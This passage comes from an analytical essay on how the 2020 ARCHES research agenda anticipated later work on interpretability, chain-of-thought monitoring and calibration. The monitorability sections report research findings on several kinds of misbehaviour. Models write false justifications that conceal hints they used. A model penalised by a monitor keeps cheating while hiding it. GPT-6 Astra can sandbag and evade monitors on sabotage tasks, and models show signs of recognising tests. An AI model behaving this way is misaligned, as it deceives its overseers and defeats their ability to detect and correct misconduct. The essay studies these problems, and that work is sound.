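### Measuring changes of meaning

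Reading every paper between an old name and a new one is slow, and researchers have automated some of the work. In *Follow the Leader*, Soni and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that a program adjusts until they predict which other words tend to appear near it. They made one set of embeddings from the oldest 500,000 documents in a collection and another from the newest 500,000, rotated one set to line it up with the other, and compared each word's neighbours. After removing people's names and other false alarms, they kept the 1,000 words whose neighbours had changed most.

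Next they scored each use of these words according to which set of embeddings better predicted the text around it. For a word *w* with nearby words *c*, the score is

$$r = \sum_{c} \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(c \mid w)}{P_{\text{old}}(c \mid w)}$$

Suppose "funds" is 40 times as likely to appear near "laundering" under the new embeddings as under the old. An opinion with "funds" near it gains log 40, or about 3.7. If "shirts" is only a twentieth as likely, an opinion with "shirts" near it loses about 3.0. A high total means the document uses "laundering" in its newer sense. A document's final score is that of its highest-scoring word, and Soni and colleagues compare it only with documents from the same year, so an opinion from 1975 is not penalized for its age.

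They also applied the method to 2.4 million computer science abstracts. After they allowed for age, length, content and other factors, abstracts in the top quarter for up-to-date usage had about twice the expected citations of those in the bottom quarter. For court opinions the ratio was 1.6. Soni and colleagues don't conclude that new wording causes more citations. Their example is a 2003 paper on Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a method for finding topics in large collections of text. The paper gave a new meaning to "LDA", which researchers already used for linear discriminant analysis, but it probably became famous because the method was powerful.

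This technique detects when a word acquires a second meaning, so it can help identify the jingle fallacy. It is little help against the jangle fallacy because it tracks one word at a time. It does not even connect "LDA" with the phrase "Latent Dirichlet Allocation", a limitation Soni and colleagues hoped to fix in later work.

A paper can use a word early without anybody copying it. Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein (2022), in *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence*, tried to measure the copying. They collected 36,645 papers on computational linguistics from 1990 to 2019 and found 2,910 words whose meaning had shifted. "Attention", for instance, went from its everyday sense to a technical one in neural networks around 2015. They used embeddings that represent each occurrence of a word separately, so they could sort the occurrences into old and new senses and list which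 papers used the new sense each year.

They turned these lists into estimates of influence with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks:

$$\lambda(t, w) = c_w + \sum_{i:\, t_i < t} \alpha_{p_i}\, \kappa(t - t_i)$$

Here λ is the expected number of new-sense uses of the word *w* in year *t*, and *c* is the number expected without influence from earlier papers. Each earlier use in a paper *p* adds that paper's influence α, which κ reduces over time. Suppose a word would get two uses a year without that influence. Last year two papers used it, with influences of 3 and 1, and half of a paper's influence remains after a year. The expected number this year is 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.

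In practice, only the counts are known, so the influences have to be inferred from them. The single word in this example cannot distinguish the two papers, because both used it in the same year. But their vocabularies differ when compared over thousands of words, and a paper scores highly if many of the new word senses it used early became common afterwards.

Papers in the top tenth for this kind of influence during their first two years received about three times as many citations over the next three years as papers in the bottom half. That ratio fell to about 1.2 when Soni and colleagues accounted for early citations, topic and the spread of newly popular words. Adding the measure to a model that already included these factors improved its predictions of later citations in 13 of 14 years, but only slightly. The average squared error fell from 0.520 to 0.511.

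The more serious limitation for assigning credit is that the model can attribute a new usage only to papers in its collection. If an idea starts elsewhere, the first paper in the collection to adopt it may get the credit, and Soni and colleagues warn about such "fast followers". A collection of conference papers would leave out ARCHES, so a conference paper that took its vocabulary from ARCHES would appear to be the source.

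Including ARCHES in the collection would not help much. Soni and colleagues dropped every word that occurred fewer than 30 times, so a rare coinage would be left out even if it clearly came from one document. They also kept only tokens made up entirely of letters, which would exclude "single/single" because of its slash.

Other researchers have measured influence through topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. Soni and colleagues cite a 2018 study of scholarly influence by Gerow and colleagues as an example, and argue that topics give a coarser picture than changes in individual words. That coarseness might help in finding renamed problems, because a topic may persist when a field replaces one term but keeps the surrounding vocabulary.

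### Where similarity of wording misleads

A language model could instead compare ARCHES with later papers directly, without the steps above. The usual method is to turn each passage into an embedding and measure how close the embeddings are. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich, 2025) explains the underlying assumption that meaning comes from context, so words used in similar contexts have similar meanings.

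The assumption that terms with similar meanings appear in similar contexts works well for ordinary synonyms. It is less reliable for two research communities that don't read each other's work, because they may use different methods, datasets and standard examples as well as different terms. For example, a procurement officer who keeps part of an acceptance test secret from a contractor reasons much as Critch and Krueger do about withheld specifications, but the two discussions share little of the context that such a comparison relies on.

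In judging Direction 2, the more common error is probably to treat two different problems as the same because their wording is similar. "The system reports a calibrated probability that the image shows a dog" and "the system reports a calibrated probability that the other system is aligned" are nearly the same sentence, but only the first describes a task with known answers to check against. A similarity score would match them, and an inattentive reader would too.

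Changes in word meaning over time also cause trouble. Simons and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on contemporary text may flatten or misrepresent the vocabulary of earlier periods. AI researchers can change what they mean by a word within six years, so a model trained on recent papers may apply the newer meaning to a document from 2020. Researchers can train the model further on texts from the field, as Soni and colleagues did in 2022, but Simons and colleagues still want language models to support interpretation by scholars, not replace it. For ARCHES, a similarity search can propose candidates, and a person then has to apply the three questions to each one. Benchmarks that automatically match ideas to later papers have the same weakness.

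### Names that were already in use

When ARCHES came out, "interpretability" was already another name for the problem in its Direction 1. Critch and Krueger note that transparency and explainability together are "sometimes called 'interpretability'", so the change of name doesn't show whether ARCHES was early.

The newer name, "interpretability", is also ambiguous. In his follow-up post of November 2020, Critch listed the area as "Interpretability in ML" and noted that not everyone distinguishes interpretability from transparency and explainability. He thought a useful distinction could be drawn, and named Cynthia Rudin as the main advocate of a narrower meaning, in which a system is interpretable if its structure is clear enough that looking inside it leaves little to explain. Building a good tool for examining an opaque network is interpretability research in the broad sense, but the network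 is still not interpretable in Rudin's sense. Counting papers that contain the word would mix the two meanings.

Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, also changed the meaning of one of its central terms in less than six months. ARCHES used "existential safety" to mean preventing human extinction. In the November post, he defined it to cover any risk comparable to extinction in moral significance, and said this was a bit more general than before. A later paper on existential safety might therefore cite ARCHES and yet address a question that ARCHES had deliberately set aside.

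Critch and Krueger themselves renamed "alignment" as "delegation". They acknowledge that numerous authors had already studied how one AI system could serve one person "under the name 'alignment'", and they cite agendas from 2014, 2016 and 2018. They preferred "delegation" because it extends more naturally to several people. The meaning of "aligned" is fairly clear when a system serves one person, but much less clear when it serves a hundred people who disagree. With several AI systems, "alignment" could also mean either that each system is aligned or only that the group as a whole is.

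Later in 2020, a reader who had heard Critch interviewed about ARCHES concluded in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* that single/single delegation "essentially is the alignment problem". The test mostly supports this, since the question is the same and a chain of citations links the two. But the criteria for success differ slightly, because delegation in ARCHES also requires that people can regain control when instructions fail. Critch made this point in the interview when he said of a powerful system that "you can imagine it looking after you, but not letting you control it". Such a system might count as aligned, but it would be a failure of delegation.

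### Following the terms coined in ARCHES

Broad names like "transparency" are no use for tracing influence because they were already common before ARCHES. A coined term is better evidence because a later author who writes "single/single delegation" in the ARCHES sense very likely got the phrase from ARCHES or from somebody who had read it. The absence of the phrase is much weaker evidence against influence, since a researcher can adopt an idea and describe it in plainer words.

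"Prepotence" is an imperfect marker because "prepotent" was already an English word meaning very powerful or predominant. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this and say they chose "prepotence" over the more standard noun, "prepotency". They also note that the equivalent words in several Latin-derived languages mean "arrogant" or "overbearing". Psychologists use "prepotent response" for a habitual reaction that a person has to suppress. A raw count would include all of these uses, so each one needs to be read in context.

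The delegation labels have a different weakness because people alter them. In the interview, Critch himself used "single/single alignment" to describe how other researchers see the problem, and then kept using the phrase. His November post sorts research areas by labels such as "Single/Single", without the word "delegation". It also adds two categories that ARCHES did not have, "Zero/Single" and "Zero/Multi", for research that involves AI systems but no human stakeholder. A search for the exact phrase "single/single delegation" would miss much of this.

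The clearest uses of the coined terms are from 2020. The Future of Life Institute introduced its interview by referring to "what Andrew calls prepotent AI systems", which presents the term as Critch's own and not yet the field's. In *The Need for Better Terminology*, the writer adopts both "delegation" and "prepotence", argues that prepotence may be a more useful concept than superintelligence, and wonders whether a superintelligence that was not prepotent would make sense. Before the interview, the writer had assumed that solving alignment would prevent an existential catastrophe, but afterwards they found it plausible that individually aligned systems could still cause one by interacting badly. This is evidence of an effect on one reader's beliefs, but not on anybody's research.

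Three years after ARCHES, *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, used "multi/single delegation" for several people depending on one AI system, such as an office assistant that serves a whole team. It also called for a formal theory of "multi/multi delegation", in which many systems serve many people. Both terms have the same meanings as in ARCHES, but Critch co-wrote both papers, so the match shows only that he kept using his own terms.

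A search for "prepotent AI" on the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 returned one paper besides ARCHES, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). It covers the subject for which Critch and Krueger introduced prepotence, but its headings include more familiar terms, such as "The Capability–Control Problem" and "Literal Human Extinction". The result does not show that the paper uses the word "prepotent", because a search engine can return a paper on a related topic. One search of one server also cannot show that nobody uses the word.

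A second example from 2026 is a possible match under a different name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "singular governance" for cases where one organization controls every agent in a system, such as a company whose AI agent hands out work to others across its departments. This closely resembles single/multi delegation, since ARCHES allows a sufficiently united institution to count as one stakeholder. But singular governance depends on who controls the agents, while single/multi delegation depends on whom they serve. A company could control every agent in a system that serves thousands of customers with conflicting interests, and ARCHES would not class that system as single/multi delegation. One versus many is also an obvious way to sort cases, so without a chain of citations back to ARCHES, independent invention is at least as likely as borrowing.

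The clear later uses found here come from Critch himself or from people responding directly to the interview with him. They suggest that some readers learned the framework in 2020, but not that it became common vocabulary.

They are even less relevant to Directions 1 to 3, because Critch and Krueger described those almost entirely in words that other researchers already used. The closest they came to coining a term was "meta calibration", which they used in Direction 2 for a system's awareness that its own calibration is imperfect. It would be a poor marker, since anyone working on calibration could come up with the same phrase.

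## Evidence from later research: transparency after 2020

Two lines of research could count as later versions of Direction 1. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. In work on the chain of thought, they study how much an overseer can learn from the text a language model writes before it answers. These lines roughly correspond to what Critch and Krueger asked for under the heading of transparency and explainability, namely ways to inspect a system's inner workings and explanations faithful to its reasoning.

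### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability research. In the narrowest, a study is mechanistic only if it makes a causal claim, for example that switching off one part of a network changes the answer. A broader use covers any exploration of a model's internals. Some people use the word for a particular community of researchers, and others for the whole field of interpretability. LIME, which explains a prediction without looking inside the model, is mechanistic only in that last sense.

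*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to work on image models. It reports that an older community of researchers studying language models was mostly unaware of the term at the time. These researchers later complained that those who adopted the term ignored their methods, such as probing. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to read some fact, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. The method is much older than the term, but many people now count it as mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, includes work from as early as 1986, 34 years before ARCHES, in the field's history.

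### Sparse autoencoders

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues hoped someone would find a way to separate the meanings of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The best-known attempt is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of the network they are studying.

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activity of one layer, which is a list of numbers for each word.
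2. Have the autoencoder turn each list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry stands for a candidate feature.
3. Have it rebuild the original list from the few features that are active.
4. Train it to rebuild accurately while keeping the features' total activity low.
5. Read the passages in which a feature is most active and give the feature a name.
6. Turn the feature up or down inside the language model and see whether the output changes as the name would suggest.

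The training in step 4 minimizes

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where *h* is the original activity, *ĥ* is the rebuilt version, *f* is the list of features and λ sets the price of using them. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activity 3 and 4. The autoencoder could rebuild this from one feature per neuron, at strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7. If it also has a feature that points along (0.6, 0.8), it can use that one alone at strength 5. Both versions are exact, but the second is cheaper, so training favours it. This is how a pattern spread over several neurons can become a single feature.

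The sparsity penalty favors descriptions that use few features, but the model itself may not use those features. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could easily name. A year later, Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted millions from a commercial model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But reconstructing a model's activity from its features loses information. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-4 on reconstructed activity in 2024, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and gave the technique lower priority.

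### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing this in March 2025. They first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a block of the network from its input, so they can stand in for the block. For a given prompt, the researchers swap in the transcoders, add a correction for the transcoders' errors, and hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. One feature's direct influence on another is then its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The researchers calculate these influences, discard the ones that hardly affect the answer, and draw the rest as a graph. They then change some of the features in the original model to check whether the effects match the graph.

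A Claude model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first activated features for Texas. Those features, together with features for "capital", then activated features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

Another of their examples illustrates Critch and Krueger's complaint in Direction 1 about after-the-fact rationalizations. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. The graph shows how this explanation differed from the actual calculation. The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

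### Words the model is disposed to say

By January 2025, mechanistic interpretability was a large enough field to have a paper listing its unsolved problems, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025). The paper's contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and more than a dozen other organisations. They wanted better methods and better ways of applying them to practical goals.

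Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which finds the words a model is disposed to say even when it doesn't say them. At each word of a text, a language model keeps a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to this list at one layer would alter the model's final layer, at that word and at every later one. They average the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

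$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers, ℓ is the layer, *t* is the position of the change and *t′* is a position where it has an effect. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the general tendency. To read the model at a given moment, the researchers multiply its current activity by the averaged table, then apply the step the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. This produces a ranked list of words.

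When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" along the way, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that were not explicit in the output. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Sometimes "fake" and "fictional" appeared, which the researchers took as a sign that the model recognized a test. Removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour.

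Changing the representations also changed what the model could do. Without them it still wrote fluently, but it struggled with complex reasoning, so the words are not just a by-product. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and in roughly the first third of the layers it produces mostly noise. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model, so the technique is not limited to Anthropic's own systems.

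This line of research passes the identity test for the inspection half of Direction 1. It addresses the same question, and its standard of success is much the same. ARCHES called for records that would expose undesirable patterns of reasoning before they led to harm, and a list containing "secretly" and "trick" is an early version of such a record. The papers also form an unbroken chain from feature visualization through *Zoom In* to sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, but the first two links are older than ARCHES. "Mechanistic interpretability" is a new name for part of a problem that ARCHES described and other people had already begun to solve.

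### What researchers measure in a chain of thought

Jason Wei and colleagues popularized chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, 20 months after ARCHES. The method gets a language model to write out intermediate steps, which improves its answers to hard questions. Developers later trained models to routinely write long passages of this kind, which overseers could read. Researchers measure three properties of this text.

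| Property | Question | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect what produced the answer? | Change something that alters the answer and see whether the text shows it |
| Monitorability | Can a reader tell from the text what the model is doing or will do? | Give the text to a monitor and count what it catches and misses |
| Controllability | Can the model shape the text on request? | Ask for reasoning in a certain form and count how often the model complies |

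A chain of thought can be unfaithful in detail and still be easy to monitor. For example, a model might leave out half of what influenced it but still write that it is about to cheat.

Anthropic tested faithfulness in April 2025 by adding hints to exam questions. If a model answers B without a hint and C with a hint that points to C, the hint evidently changed the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

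The hint test may be too strict. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued at the ACL computational linguistics conference that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The figures of 25% and 39% therefore show how often the written steps mentioned using a hint, and may understate how often they reflected its influence.

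Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help. Exame also reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. Perhaps the reasoning swayed the monitor, or models from one family share blind spots, as the institute warned. In other experiments, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

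### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this kind of oversight a new and fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions might affect it. The group included Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several competing laboratories.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported low controllability across leading models. This was fairly reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning text can't easily make it misleading. Controllability rose within six months. Forkast, a trade publication, gives scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

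OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, stated that the new model was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that it had found no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and that these results came mainly from such adversarial tests. But according to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company's standard monitorability evaluations also showed a decline. The overview concluded that researchers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on the chain of thought.

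Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, an architecture that lets a model do more of its computation without writing it out as text. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) gives reasons to expect the decline to continue. The researchers used two indirect measures, controllability and how well a model reasons without writing out its steps. Models that were better at predicting text also reasoned better without writing, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, could make the chain of thought more controllable, and so could training on text written by other models. The researchers call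 both measures imperfect, but infer from them that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

### Is monitorability the problem ARCHES described?

Like Critch and Krueger, faithfulness researchers ask whether an explanation in ordinary language matches the reasoning behind a particular decision, and they measure success the same way. The ARCHES example was a separate program that wrote captions to justify an image classifier's choices, while a chain of thought is part of how the model reaches its answer. But the ARCHES requirement doesn't depend on which system writes the explanation.

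A chain of papers on transparency also does not include ARCHES. In April 2020, several weeks before ARCHES appeared, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg published an article on explanations of language systems that separated faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. Miles Turpin and colleagues applied the distinction to chains of thought in 2023. They arranged example questions so that the right answer was always "A", which pushed models towards choosing "A", and found that the models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

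Monitorability is a narrower aim than faithfulness, because a monitor needs only enough information to catch misconduct, not a complete account of the reasoning. If a model misread an X-ray and no misconduct was involved, a highly monitorable chain of thought could do little to explain the error. Faithfulness research applies the ARCHES transparency problem to a new kind of text. Monitorability research overlaps with that problem on catching misconduct, which was a large part of the case for transparency in ARCHES and the purpose Critch and Krueger cared about most.

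### The warning about explanations that convince

ARCHES warned that rewarding convincing explanations teaches a system to deceive. This could have turned out to be wrong if honest explanations had been the easiest to make convincing, because the training would then have done no harm.

The closest test came in 2025, when Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for chains of thought in which a monitor saw an intention to cheat. Under enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The monitor was another AI system and the aim was to look innocent, so the case doesn't match ARCHES exactly, but the mechanism is the one Critch and Krueger described. Training rewarded the model for text the monitor approved of, and the model could get that approval without being honest. Anthropic's experiment with rewarded hints is weaker evidence because it rewarded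 answers, not explanations. The rise in missed violations from 19% to 51% fits the warning but can't confirm it until somebody explains the cause.

The verdict on this proposal is "anticipated" because Critch and Krueger made a specific claim about training that later experiments supported. The claim went only modestly beyond what people knew in 2020. OpenAI had described in 2017 how a simulated robot hand, trained on human approval, learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Critch and Krueger applied the same lesson to explanations, about five years before Baker and colleagues showed the effect in a chain of thought.

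### Transparency as a training objective

A guideline from OpenAI makes the proposal to use transparency measures in training look at first like a mistake. In late September 2026, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the structured safety arguments that it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

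The model is rewarded according to a grader's score, so if the grader can read the model's reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever reasoning scores well. The guideline is meant to prevent this, so it follows from the ARCHES warning about convincing explanations. The guideline doesn't address whether a measure of transparency should itself be a training objective.

The guideline is also partly a precaution. Graders accidentally saw chains of thought in some of OpenAI's training runs, and the company found little sign that this had damaged monitorability. Redwood Research, an outside group, mostly agreed with the company's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. A small amount of pressure on chains of thought from grading may do no noticeable harm, but nobody knows how much is safe.

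A group that includes Krueger himself has tried the ARCHES proposal almost directly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in half of its attempts and "no" in the other half. If its reasoning text is always the same, the text carries no information about the answer. If a reader can always tell the answer from the text, the text carries one bit, the maximum here. If the reader can be 90% sure each time, it carries about 0.53 bits.

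An overseer usually wants to know one thing about the output, such as whether the model's code cheats on a test. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) splits the total accordingly:

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = I(Y; Z \mid X) + I(O; Z \mid X, Y)$$

*X* is the prompt, *Z* is the chain of thought, *O* is the output and *Y* is the property of interest. Training raises the total on the left, but the whole gain could be in the last term, which covers everything about the output except *Y*. If the total rose from 0.5 to 0.9 bits while the chain of thought still carried 0.2 bits about cheating, an overseer looking for cheating would be no better off. The paper shows that raising the total can't make monitoring worse as long as training only adds relevant information to the chain of thought, but acknowledges that training may not meet this condition. In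 its experiments, higher mutual information generally went with more accurate monitors.

Anwar and colleagues tested the objective on three models with deliberately damaged chains of thought. The damage came from training for shorter reasoning, training against a monitor, and training on artificial documents. The objective restored most or all of the lost monitorability in each case. It also made monitors better at predicting unsafe behaviour in undamaged models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a summary for the forum LessWrong, argues that the objective avoids the usual danger because it involves no monitor for the model to learn to satisfy. The objective still puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, and a cautious developer might want to see it work on a much larger model before using it.

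The measures that ARCHES suggested varied in quality. It proposed rewarding explanations that help people predict what will happen next, and mutual information does something similar for the model's own output. But it also suggested rewarding explanations that people or an automated system rate as understandable, and building people's preference for simple explanations into the objective. A simple, clear and false explanation would score well on both. By 2026 researchers had good reason to avoid such rewards, and ARCHES had already given one in 2020 when it warned about convincing explanations under the same heading.

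This proposal is therefore best rated a "partial match". Experiments support the general idea, although one of its main advocates also helped propose it. Some of the suggested measures were poor. Developers also haven't consistently followed the related suggestion to change a system's architecture to make it easier to explain, and critics faulted Astra's design for doing the opposite.

### What "mainstream" means

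A topic can be mainstream because many people publish on it or because people outside the speciality have to deal with it. Transparency was mainstream in the first sense before ARCHES. Researchers had submitted their papers for ACL 2020 by December 2019, and the conference already had a track for interpretability and model analysis. Mechanistic interpretability took longer and had its own workshop at ICML in July 2024. The surveys of 2025 and 2026 are the same kind of evidence, because people write surveys when there are too many papers for a newcomer to read.

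The second sense describes a later change, and most of the evidence for it comes from one company. OpenAI added monitorability results to the system cards of models it had already released, going back to o3, and published much of the test suite so that other developers could report results from the same tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in October 2026 the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system used probes to look for patterns in a model's internal activity. The following month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse model internals, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November,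 states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

These are things Critch and Krueger wanted developers to do before releasing a powerful system, and they are better evidence of change than a growing number of papers, but they don't amount to an industry norm. Fortune reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to the news about Astra's architecture in September by urging the company to lead the creation of an industry-wide standard on chain-of-thought monitorability.

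## Evidence from later research: calibration and verification after 2020

Researchers still use the names "calibration" and "formal verification", so later work on Directions 2 and 3 is easy to find, but it can easily be misjudged because the systems under study have changed. Most of the calibration papers that ARCHES cites concern networks that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as image classifiers. By 2026, calibration papers usually concerned language models, which write their answers freely. A paper on formal verification may now prove something about a neural network, an AI system in a simulated environment, or a program that an AI system wrote.

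### Confidence in words

A classifier gives every answer on its list a probability, and a researcher can compare those probabilities with the results. A language model instead assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It may split its probability between "30 September" and "September 30", so neither number shows how likely the date is.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by having a model propose an answer and then asking it whether the answer was true. The model had only two possible replies, so the probability it gave to "true" could serve as a confidence score. They found that large models were well calibrated on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of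 question.

The same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic problems, for example as "high confidence" or "90%". The statements stayed moderately well calibrated when the problems changed. Users can read these statements, but a model that people reward for sounding sure may learn to write "90%" more often without being right more often.

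In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues ask a model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups. The method doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. If ten answers give the same date in different wordings, the entropy is zero. If five give one date and five give another, it is one bit, which suggests the model is making the date up. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times also scores zero, so the method misses consistent errors.

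This work passes the identity test. The aim is still for a system's confidence to match how often it is right, and researchers judge success by the same standard as in ARCHES. A chain of papers also connects this work to ARCHES, since Yarin Gal co-wrote both Farquhar's paper and two of the papers on uncertainty that ARCHES lists under Direction 2. The ARCHES example of a system that assigns probabilities to statements fits Kadavath's experiment better than it fits an image classifier.

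### Why guessing pays

Language models often invent an answer when they don't know one, which is called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination persists largely because of how developers grade their models.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing. If a model knows 60 of the answers on a 100-question test and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 60 by admitting what it doesn't know. If it guesses, it can expect to score 72, but it also gives about 28 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its scoring guide might still place "I don't know" below a fair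 answer that contained a fabrication.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer costs three points. (The paper prints two, but the formula gives three.) The guesser's 28 mistakes now cost 84 points, so its score falls from 72 to −12, while the model that abstains still has 60. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule. They expect a separate hallucination test to have little influence while the best-known rankings go on rewarding guesses.

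This is a mathematical argument supported by a survey of benchmarks, and it would be stronger with an experiment in which new grading changed a model's behaviour. Mehul Damani and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025. They had a model report its confidence with each answer, gave it one point for a right answer, and subtracted the squared difference between its confidence and the result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect to lose 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 points to this penalty if it reports 60% confidence, and 0.40 if it reports 100%. Training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while the usual right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse.

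### A second meaning of "calibrated"

An earlier paper by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), uses "calibrated" in a different sense from Direction 2. Its title therefore does not imply that the calibration Critch and Krueger recommended would make models invent facts.

They are describing a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. Take all the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability. In the 2025 paper's version of the definition, the model is calibrated if these make up the same share of its own output as of the text it learned from. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how much is missing. If that share is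 *s*, and δ is the model's miscalibration, then

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \text{small terms}$$

where the small terms shrink as the training text grows and as the number of possible wrong answers rises. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model can avoid this limit by being miscalibrated in the pretraining sense, which is a different problem from being miscalibrated in the ARCHES sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise writes "I don't know". It would imitate human writing poorly, but it could be perfectly calibrated in the ARCHES sense because it would be right whenever it claimed to be sure.

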